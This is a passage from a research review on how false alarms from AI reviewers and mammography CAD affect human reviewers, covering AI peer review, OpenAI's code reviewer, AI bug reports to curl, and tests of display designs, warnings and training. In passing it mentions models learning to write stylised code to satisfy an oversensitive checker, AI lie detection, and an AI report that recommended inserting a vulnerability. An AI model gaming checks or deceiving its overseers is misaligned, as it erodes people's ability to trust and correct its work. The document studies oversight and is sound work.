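The scientists rated 14–18% of the AI criticisms as incorrect or unclear, depending on the model, compared with 8% for the human reviewer they thought best on each paper and 21% for the one they thought worst. AI reviewers therefore raised false alarms about as often as some of the human reviewers journals already use. But when two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, so any single rating is uncertain.

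These rates are higher than most of Zubeldia and colleagues' figures. The models were older, and the scientists had no "ambiguous" category for correctness. The scientists also knew the norms of their fields, about which an AI judge may be as poorly informed as the AI reviewer. In comments on the AI reviews, they complained most often that a criticism ignored these norms. For example, one model criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps that material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it.

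Another common mistake was to flag something as missing when the paper contained it. A model flagged a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in its data, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. Anyone can reject this flag by rereading the methods, but only a specialist could answer the one about particle physics.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. These were correct 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the rest, so a reader has little reason to dismiss a flag just because no human raised it. Two AI reviewers that raise the same flag may be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

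*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members then completed 5,834 questionnaires, each on a single review, and about a third of these were on AI reviews. They scored each statement about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

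AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also scored 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors themselves and 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues. In written comments, some people complained that the long AI reviews made extra work for them.

Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and the survey doesn't show whether it changed for the better. Almost half (49.4%) thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. People who expect an AI to miss things have less reason to assume the work is sound when it flags nothing. But the survey was voluntary, and it recorded opinions about errors without checking them.

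### OpenAI's rule for showing a flag

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI put into everyday use after its earlier research on CriticGPT. It reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own code, though it doesn't comment on all of them. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users.

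OpenAI accepted a modest loss of sensitivity so that developers would trust the comments they did see. Its reasoning was that people bypass a noisy tool, which then protects nobody. By its rule, a comment is worth showing if

P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost > 0

The saving is the trouble that a correct comment prevents. Checking a comment takes the developer effort whether the comment is right or wrong. The false-alarm harm is any further damage from a wrong comment, for example if she breaks working code or takes the next comment less seriously.

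Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, the rule becomes 60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) > 0, or 70P > 15. The tool should show any comment with more than about a 21% chance of being right. If a false alarm wastes 40 minutes instead, the rule becomes 100P > 45, and the tool should show only comments with more than a 45% chance. A comment with a 30% chance of being right saves six minutes on average in the first case and loses 15 in the second.

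The best cut-off also depends on how much time catching the bug saves. If a comment would save ten hours when correct, it is worth showing at about a 7% chance of being correct, even if a false alarm wastes 40 minutes. Slower checking raises the cut-off, from 21% to 57% if checking takes 30 minutes in the original example. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right.

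If false alarms also make developers overlook other bugs, that loss is part of the harm false alarms do. None of the experiments with AI critics measured it, so companies can't set this part of the rule from evidence. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance "an opinionated guess" and let users ask for more or fewer comments.

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train models that write code, where more false alarms are acceptable. No developer reads the warnings, so nobody spends time checking them or starts ignoring them, which removes much of the harm from false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about what the code was meant to do, which a reviewer of real projects often has to guess. False alarms can still do harm in training, because a model may learn to write overcautious or stylised code to satisfy an oversensitive checker. And if people judge the critiques during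 training, as OpenAI's trainers did with CriticGPT, they again have to spend time checking them.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. They did so after 46% of comments on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and 53% of comments on code written by people. These rates don't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or change sound code after a wrong comment convinces her. Authors often have Codex make the change, which may take less effort than checking whether the comment is right.

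More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but this leaves out everyone who didn't react. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to judge comments, and Trębacz said they found this very hard when they weren't responsible for the code. The true rate of false alarms may therefore be difficult to establish even with expert help.

### AI-written bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received both good and bad AI-written reports. In 2019, the project began paying rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

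Stenberg put much of the decline down to AI. In the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he analysed one report that described a crash in a function that didn't exist. Disproving such reports took time and wore the maintainers down, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. The programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so because of false alarms, curl lost an incentive that had also brought in valid reports. The rewards had probably encouraged people to submit whatever an AI produced, so the 2025 figures reflect those people's behaviour as well as the AI's accuracy.

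The quality of reports then recovered quickly. By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). daily.dev's summary of that post (also titled *High-Quality Chaos*) adds that a poll by Stenberg found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. In October, Stenberg described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but much too wordy (2026, *ignore the slop*).

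The false-alarm rate in the most recent batch depends heavily on what counts as false. On 5 November 2026, a scanner run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one described the problem backwards. Judged as vulnerabilities, which is what the scanner called them, 40 of the 45 flags were wrong (89%), but only four (9%) pointed to nothing that needed fixing.

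The backwards report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it described. iabervon had warned of this danger in the discussion of Sashiko, but here the maintainers recognised the mistake.

A year earlier, two other AI scanners had flagged 809 potential issues in curl. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 17 October 2025 that about 15% were confirmed problems, a rate far below the 41 real flaws out of 45, though the tools and standards differ. Progress has been uneven, however. In May 2026, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues judged that one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives.

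Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' workload, and true flags, like false ones, can take attention away from other work. In his October slides, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, he said he was receiving about ten reports a day. The project decided to handle minor vulnerabilities in public, partly to cope. By 14 November it had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, and Stenberg wrote that it was a challenge to make room for developing curl itself.

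The project also uses AI reviewers on proposed changes to its code. Stenberg says that after the human reviewers run out of problems to report, the AI often finds another one or two, and is right more often than not. Much as radiologists were meant to do with CAD, people search the code first, so the AI's false alarms can't distract them from that search. But reviewers who know the AI will check the code afterwards may search less carefully.

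### Little evidence about unflagged flaws

OpenAI, AAAI-26 and curl recorded how people responded to flags. None recorded how often reviewers missed other flaws because of those flags, or because the AI had flagged nothing. Reviewers could still be missing flaws for these reasons even if fewer bugs get through.

Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer of the changes OpenAI accepts now need bug fixes later, but this could happen even if developers had become less careful. Suppose developers working alone find 60 of every 100 bugs. An AI then flags 70 of the 100, and the developers fix all of those but search less carefully for the other 30, finding nine instead of 18. The number of bugs that get through falls from 40 to 21, so the tool looks like a success, but it would have fallen to 12 if the developers had searched as carefully as before.

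Trębacz said in her talk that people had begun to rely on the reviewer and might assume that code it approved was safe to deploy. She said that OpenAI monitors how many issues still get through and that the problem was not yet prominent, but she gave no figures.

There is better evidence that AI reviewers miss flaws. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos and OpenAI's scanner had nothing left to report in curl. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then found six vulnerabilities in curl within days. AISLE sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in publicising the contrast. The case shows that code can still have vulnerabilities when two strong tools have nothing left to report, but it doesn't show that anyone searched less carefully because of those results.

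In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting necessary information rather than inserting a mistake. A person who relied on these systems would be especially likely to overlook such gaps. The test had no human reviewers, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. The best made 512, and the worst, which caught 30 errors, made 125.

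A company with a widely used AI code reviewer could measure the effect on people directly by hiding the AI's low-confidence comments on a random half of code changes, then counting the bugs later found in places the AI had never flagged. If there were more of these bugs in the changes where developers saw the comments, that would be evidence that doubtful flags make people miss other flaws.

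## Tests of when, how and how often to show flags

A designer can change how people respond to false alarms without making the machine more accurate, by holding the flags back until the reviewer has searched alone, showing them only on request, grading them by confidence, or limiting how many appear. Most tests of these designs kept the machine's false alarms the same throughout, so they can show which design led to fewer errors with a given machine, but not how much of the difference came from reviewers handling false alarms better.

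### Marks that appear after a first search

Under the rules for CAD, radiologists should read the films before they see the marks, but in Kunar and colleagues' earlier experiments, students saw the boxes from the start. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two approaches. Twenty students judged 1,000 films each way, and 10% of the films had a cancer. As in the earlier experiments, the boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers, and the films with the other cancers had a misplaced box or none.

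Students missed 29% of the cancers when the box was there from the start, and 21% when they answered first, then saw any box and could change their answer. The number of false reports did not differ significantly.

The improvement came from films with a box in the wrong place. The order made no significant difference on films with no box. When the box was right, students who had searched first missed 11% of the cancers instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that they sometimes stuck to their first answer and dismissed a correct box.

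So whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is right. At these miss rates, the delay would stop helping once the machine correctly marked between 75% and 85% of cancers, depending on how Kunar's averages weight the three kinds of film. If the machine marked 90%, students who searched first would miss more cancers than those who saw the box at once, unless they also came to trust the more accurate machine more.

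It is also unclear why students did better on films with a misplaced box. They spent about 1.3 seconds on the first look and half a second on the next, so their second search can't have been very careful. As in the earlier experiments, they could get credit for a cancer by accepting a false box elsewhere on the film. But if that was the reason, they should also have accepted more false boxes on healthy films, and they didn't. Kunar found no overall difference in discrimination and calls the pattern puzzling.

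*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 2004 experiment with radiologists by Bin Zheng's group. Marks that appeared with the image made the radiologists find fewer of the unmarked lesions. Marks that appeared after the radiologists had made a first interpretation had little effect, helpful or harmful.

People may also search less carefully if they know help is coming. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming. Kunar thinks the lower miss rate counts against this worry, but the experiment had no condition without CAD, so it can't show whether the first search was as thorough as usual. In the Milan experiment, wrong advice misled breast radiologists almost as often when it came after their first judgement as when it came before,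 which is another reason for caution.

### Marks on request

In Kunar's other experiment, students gave a first answer and then chose whether to check with CAD. They chose to check only 34% of films, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, but made fewer false reports (17% compared with 30%). On the films they checked, a false box led to more false reports than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because students tended to check films they already had doubts about. Kunar discarded 14% of the answers, nearly all because students had pressed a key within a fifth of a second, so some students were probably not searching seriously.

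Researchers in the Netherlands built a system that shows each of its marks only if the reader clicks on that spot. The mark is an outline with a score for how likely the spot is to be cancer. A false mark therefore stays hidden unless she was already looking at that spot, so it can't draw her away from the rest of the film. The system also can't point out a cancer she has overlooked, because it only helps her judge spots she has noticed.

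*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports the first test. Four screening radiologists and five other people who could read mammograms judged 120 cases with and without the system. Forty cases had a cancer that the original screening had missed but was visible in hindsight. Readers marked each finding and rated how suspicious it was. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they located at thresholds that would recall at most 10% of healthy women, rose from 25.1% without the system to 34.8% with it. Average reading time hardly changed (85 seconds without the system, 86 with it).

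The software had 587 marks available, 546 of them false. On average, readers opened about half of the false marks and 33 of the 41 correct ones, so about 11% of the marks they saw were correct, compared with 7% of all the marks. Each reader also left an average of five correct marks unopened on cancers she didn't report, and ordinary CAD would have shown her those marks.

Most of the improvement came from the readers who weren't radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the system. The researchers also used a formula to combine each reader's unaided ratings with the software's scores, without showing the reader anything. This raised average sensitivity to 32.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the information in the scores, and the radiologists made less use of it than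 the formula did.

Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, compared this system, which shows marks on request, with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each type of mark. Their accuracy was scored with a measure similar to the AUC, but one that covered only low rates of false reports and required the right location. The score rose from 0.57 without CAD to 0.62 with marks on request, and didn't change with ordinary marks.

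This is good evidence that the Dutch system helped more than ordinary CAD, but the two differed in more than timing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the ordinary marks came without scores, so we can't tell from the comparison whether readers benefited from not seeing the false marks or from seeing the scores. The article gives the readers' sensitivity as 84% with ordinary marks (67 of 80 cancers) and 91% on request (73 of 80). An average over 12 readers would seldom come to a whole number of cancers, so these may instead be the shares of cancers that the software marked. If so, the software was also more sensitive in the version that did better.

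Two laboratory tests found no benefit from marks on request. In *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), just over 40 lay people searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications. Without marks, they found 67.3% of the clusters and made 0.26 false reports per image. With marks on request, they found 65.7% and made 0.22. Neither difference was significant. The marks did not help them find more clusters even though they avoided false marks much better than the Dutch readers, typically opening 10 of the 200 false marks and 15 of the 36 correct ones.

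In Sabo and Sarno (2024), *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, 50 students looked for a letter T among Ls in layered images. Marks that appeared automatically raised the share of targets found by 39% and saved about 17 seconds per trial. Students who had to ask for the marks did no better than those who had none. The students were split among five versions of the display, so each group had only about ten.

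The tasks may explain the disagreement. A student who sees a T can recognise it without help, so a display that only helps with interpretation is of little use. A cancer on a mammogram can be hard to interpret even after a reader has noticed it. The original screening had missed all 40 of the cancers in the first Dutch test and 17 of the 80 in the second. Similarly, an AI critic that comments only on the lines a programmer asks about might help her decide whether something odd is a bug, but it would not warn her about a bug on a line that looked fine to her.

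### Graded marks and confidence scores

If marks show how confident the machine is in each one, a reader can discount the weak ones without learning to ignore them all. Du-Crow and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which lay people searched for clusters of dots of a particular colour. The participants found more clusters when the colour of each outline showed how likely it was to be a target than when all the outlines looked the same.

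Kneusel and Mozer tested a version without outlines, which they call soft highlighting. Forty-one people had 15 seconds to find the ten 2s in each grid of 100 handwritten digits. With soft highlighting, a digit appeared darker the more confident the simulated machine was that it was a 2. With hard highlighting, all digits above 50% confidence were equally dark and the rest were equally faint. People found more 2s with soft highlighting, although the advantage was small to moderate, and hard highlighting was barely better than no highlighting.

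In another of their experiments, 31 people decided for themselves when to stop searching, and each grid contained zero, one or two 2s. When there were two, people found more of them when the soft highlighting was more accurate. Random shading seemed to make them find fewer than no shading did. This comparison comes close to testing the effect of false alarms, but random shading also makes some real targets faint, which adds machine misses and makes those targets physically harder to see. Clicking on a wrong digit had no effect in any of these tests, so they provide little evidence of how soft highlighting affects false reports.

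Kneusel and Mozer also report an advantage for soft highlighting when people searched satellite photographs for a fast-food restaurant. Hard highlighting drew about six boxes on each photograph, and at most one could be right.

Part of their argument against plain marks rests on an apparent misreading of Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment. They cite it as finding that marks in the wrong place led to twice as many misses as no marks, but readers using CAD missed far more of the cancers with no marks than of those with marks only in the wrong places.

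A graded mark can also make a false alarm more convincing. Participants in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiments were more likely to accept a mark they had opened if it had a high score, even if the mark was false. They accepted 68% of the false marks they opened, compared with 87% of the correct ones. But the researchers gave false marks random scores from the same range as the correct marks' scores, so a high score was not evidence that a mark was right. Among correct marks, the highest scores went to the clusters that people found most easily without help. A real system's scores should be more informative, so the experiment mainly shows that people follow high scores even when they have little reason to.

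Their second experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. This score was informative, since 28 of the 40 images with a cluster scored 10, compared with 6 of the 60 without one. On images that scored 8 or more, participants made at least 34% more false reports than on the same images without the score. The increase came from unmarked places. A false alarm about a whole image can therefore lead people to see flaws in parts of it that the machine did not flag. On the 28 images with a cluster and the top score, sensitivity rose by 4.6 points, which was not significant.

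There is a similar concern about older CAD marks whose size reflected the strength of the evidence. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled a higher share of healthy women when the marks were larger, but they found no such link for cancers that showed up as calcifications. The larger marks may not have caused the extra recalls.

### The wording of an alert

Some AI systems show a message about the whole mammogram without marking a location. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four kinds of message with 36 to 39 students each. Of the 300 mammograms, 30 had a cancer. The simulated AI raised an alert on 20 of those 30 and on 90 of the 270 healthy ones.

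The alert read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Half of the groups saw no message on the other films, and the rest saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed more cancers when every film had a message, and the gap between films with and without an alert was wider. "Cancer Absent" appeared on exactly the films that had no message in the other version, so it gave students no extra information, but reading it still seems to have made them more willing to pass a film. A code-review tool that posts "no issues found" on every change it doesn't criticise could have the same effect.

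Students missed the fewest cancers with the version that showed "Cancer Present" only when the machine suspected cancer. The four versions did not differ significantly in false reports. The evidence for definite wording is weaker than the evidence for leaving out the all-clear, because wording had no significant effect on misses on average. With "Cancer Present", students were slightly better at telling cases with cancer from cases without it, but they also followed the machine's errors more closely.

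Unexpectedly, when "Cancer Likely" was the only message, students missed cancers more often when it appeared than when it didn't. Patterson and Kunar have no explanation for this, and it didn't happen when every film had a message. Nobody read the films without a machine's help, so the experiments can't show whether any version was better than no help.

### A limit on the number of marks

OpenAI's rule for code comments applies a cut-off to each flag separately, whereas a cap keeps only the highest-scoring flags in each case. Suppose one woman's films have a single mark with a score of 0.6, and another's have five marks with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes the first woman's only mark and leaves the second with four. A cap of two keeps the first woman's mark and removes three of the second woman's, most of which are probably false, since few women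 have more than one cancer.

*Computer-aided detection schemes* (Zheng, Leader and colleagues, 2004) tested caps on the number of marks the software could make, using 500 cases, 300 of them with a malignant mass. Without a cap, the software marked 237 of the masses and made 0.4 false marks per image. With a cap of two marks per case, it marked 220 masses and made 0.21 false marks per image. The cap removed nearly half of the false marks but lost 7% of the masses the software had found. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to recover the lost masses, the software made 0.3 false marks per image, still a quarter fewer than without a cap, but it marked some masses in fewer of the images that showed them.

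No radiologists read these cases, so the benefit to readers is a guess. In the earlier Pittsburgh experiment, raising the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2.0 per image seemed to do harm. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.21 may matter less, because there is less distraction to remove.

A cap on flags also suits mammograms better than code, because it would hide the most correct flags in the code with the most problems. Sashiko found six things worth changing in one series of kernel patches, and a cap of two would have hidden at least four of them.

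Extra marks don't always distract people. *Errors in Visual Search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman) reports that highlighting every item in a noisy display reduced errors, even though the highlights didn't indicate which item was the target. Perhaps this works because there are no unmarked items for people to neglect or assume are safe. That would be hard to reproduce in code, where a flaw may be anywhere or may be something missing.

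### Evidence in place of a verdict

An AI assistant can also show what it found and leave out its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Paid raters checked whether sentences in answers from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and given a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of this output and a tenth got no help, with about 72 raters in each group. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences where the AI was unsure and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

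Only the display of search results with the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations didn't mislead them.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing search results without selected quotations, or arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy, made little difference in either case.

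The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. By a later round, people from the same pool had improved their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. Professional code reviewers may be more like the practised raters than the new ones.

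The AI's wrong verdicts included both false alarms (true sentences it called inaccurate) and misses (false sentences it passed), and Jain and colleagues don't report results for the two separately.

In two later experiments, people saw several possible answers instead of one verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed raters a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions the model was unsure about. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, but the smaller change was not significant.

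Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less encouraging results with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. They showed raters three possible answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that raters would have less reason to defer to its first choice. On questions the model got wrong on its own, the majority answer of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the three answers. On questions the model got right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points. When the list included a correct answer but the model had ranked another first, raters seldom chose the correct one. On a test of detecting lies by AI models, they chose it only 11% of the time.

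One of their tasks did separate missed flaws from false reports. Raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. With the three answers, they recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (81.2%, compared with 89.7% without help) but more of the safe ones. This could reflect a change in their threshold for calling a plan unsafe. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to test cause.

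Showing several answers may work less well than showing quotations because each answer gives raters a conclusion they can adopt without checking. A code critic could follow the quotation design by showing an input and what the program does with it, without calling the result a bug. Reviewers could then check the behaviour and decide for themselves whether it was wrong.

### The designs compared

In the table, false reports are those made by people, except in the row on caps, where no people took part.

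| Design | Who took part | Effect on misses | Effect on false reports | Did the test vary false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then see marks (Kunar) | 20 students | 21%, against 29% with marks from the start | No significant difference | No |
| Choose whether to see marks (Kunar) | 19 students | 32%, against 26% with marks from the start | 17%, against 30% | No |
| Click on a place to see its mark and score (*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*) | 4 radiologists, 5 other readers | Fewer: sensitivity 34.8%, against 25.1% without CAD | Held to 10% or less in the analysis | No |
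| The same, against ordinary marks (Hupse and colleagues) | 9 radiologists, 3 residents | Fewer at the same rate of false reports; ordinary marks had no effect | Held low in the analysis | No |
| The same, in artificial images (Du-Crow and colleagues) | Just over 40 lay people | No significant difference | No significant difference | No |
| Ask for all marks at once (Sabo and Sarno) | 50 students in five groups | No better than no marks | – | No |
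| Soft instead of hard highlighting (Kneusel and Mozer) | 41 lay people | Fewer | – | Only together with machine misses |
| "Cancer Present" on suspicious films only (Patterson and Kunar) | 152 students in four groups | Fewest of four versions | No significant difference | No |
| At most two marks per case (Zheng and colleagues) | Software only | Software marked 220 masses instead of 237 | Software's false marks fell from 0.4 to 0.21 per image | Yes, but without readers |
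| Quotations without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About 72 raters per display | More accurate overall; misses not separated | Not separated | No |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | 416 raters in all | More: 81.2% of unsafe plans recognised, against 89.7% | Fewer safe plans rejected | No |

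## Tests of warnings, error rates and training

A hospital or software company can also teach reviewers about the machine's errors without changing the machine or its display. In 2023, Kunar's laboratory at the University of Warwick published three experiments on what to tell people before they begin. As in the laboratory's earlier work, participants with no medical training looked for masses pasted into mammograms. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the masses. Half of the participants first read about the benefits of the boxes, and the other half read about the risks.

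The first experiment used a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The other two used a much stronger warning that people can rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that participants should ignore them. The comparison group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that participants should use them.

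The table compares the warned group with the other group. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, meaning the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| | Mild warning, masses on 50% of films | Strong warning, cancers on 50% of films | Strong warning, cancers on 10% of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 40 | 40 | 39 |
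| Share of boxes that were right | 57% | 57% | 20% |
| Misses, box on the mass | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Misses, box elsewhere | No significant difference | Fewer (0.69) | No significant difference |
| Misses, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False reports on healthy films with a box | No significant difference | Fewer (0.72) | Fewer (0.96) |

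The strong warning made people better at rejecting false boxes, whether cancers were common or rarer. When cancers were common, it also helped people find cancers elsewhere on a film with a false box. As in the earlier experiments, accepting a false box could count as finding the cancer. The warned group accepted fewer false boxes, so they must have lost some of this undeserved credit, yet they missed fewer cancers. In the third experiment, the same loss of credit could have hidden a real improvement.

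The evidence that the warning reduced these misses is weak, though. The data were only about twice as likely if it did as if it had no effect, compared with about nine times as likely for false reports in the third experiment.

No group read a neutral message, so part of the difference may come from the encouragement to trust the boxes. A clinic that told its radiologists to ignore CAD would also have no reason to buy it. The instruction did little harm in the experiments partly because the warned participants couldn't fully obey it. They still missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place.

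The warning also did not improve detection of cancers on films without a box. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found a similar split in a flight simulation. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right.

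One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to check them. A third group also had to check, but first learned about the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.3 and the third 2.6. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.9 of six. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error, so a standing reminder to check every AI comment may not help code reviewers much.

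### Telling people the error rates

In another of Skitka's experiments, students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. People can therefore rely on a machine's silence even when they overestimate how often it misses events.

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested whether people can use published error rates. They showed 28 radiologists, some of them trainees, descriptions of mammogram cases without the mammograms. Each description gave a CAD program's verdict (cancer or no cancer), the share of women with cancer, and the shares of cancers and of healthy cases that the program flags. The radiologists then used a slider to estimate the chance that the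 woman had cancer.

If five women in 1,000 have cancer, and a program flags 95% of the women with cancer and 50% of those without it, a flagged woman has a 0.9% chance of having cancer and an unflagged woman has a 0.05% chance.

The radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. The correct answers average about 5% over all the combinations Branch and colleagues used, so the radiologists' average estimate was about 35%. In a second experiment, 25 lay people overestimated by 37 points.

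These errors were large partly because nearly all the correct answers were near the bottom of the scale. Someone who moved the slider at random would have overestimated by about 45 points. The radiologists weren't answering at random, though, because their estimates were higher when the program reported cancer. In those cases, they gave too much weight to its false-alarm rate. They made no significant use of prevalence, even though it varied tenfold.

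The lay people also decided whether to recall each woman. They recalled 83% of those the program had flagged and 38% of those it hadn't. A high recall rate can be reasonable if missing a cancer is much worse than a needless test. But they also often recalled women who had no chance of having cancer, since the program caught every cancer and hadn't flagged them.

These results suggest that an AI critic's maker shouldn't just publish its sensitivity and false-alarm rate and expect reviewers to work out how likely a flag is to be right. It would be simpler to report precision directly, for example that 15 of every 100 flags on code turned out to be right. That figure would have to come from similar work and, ideally, from the same type of flag, since AI reviewers of scientific papers, for instance, were much less reliable about mathematics than about other errors. Better figures may also fail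 to change behaviour. Readers in the University College London trial had been told how often to expect marks, but they still made little use of the correct ones.

After a verdict of no cancer, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer. If they did the same when reading films, they should search unmarked films more carefully, but readers in several experiments missed more cancers when the machine marked nothing. Those misses may therefore have more to do with how people search than with a mistaken estimate of the risk, in which case better statistics wouldn't prevent them.

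### Training with the machine's errors

People can also learn about a machine's errors by encountering them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

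In the test, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice this fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. While no alarm was on, the second group had also been requesting about a third more information (19 items a minute, compared with 14). When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, so the first group seems to have learned much the same thing from a single miss during the test.

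The training did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis. On the last fault, 74% of students ordered the wrong repair the aid recommended, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their research group that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't check more when the aid was silent.

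A wrong diagnosis is closer to a code critique that correctly warns of a bug but gets the cause wrong. It isn't quite a false alarm, because the spacecraft did have a fault. Even so, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the kind of error they have seen. Showing reviewers a critic's false flags during training should make them better at rejecting flags, but they would need separate practice with flaws the critic had missed to keep searching elsewhere.

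Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the effect of one early wrong diagnosis on 88 engineering students, using an updated version of the same simulation. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed this last wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20%).

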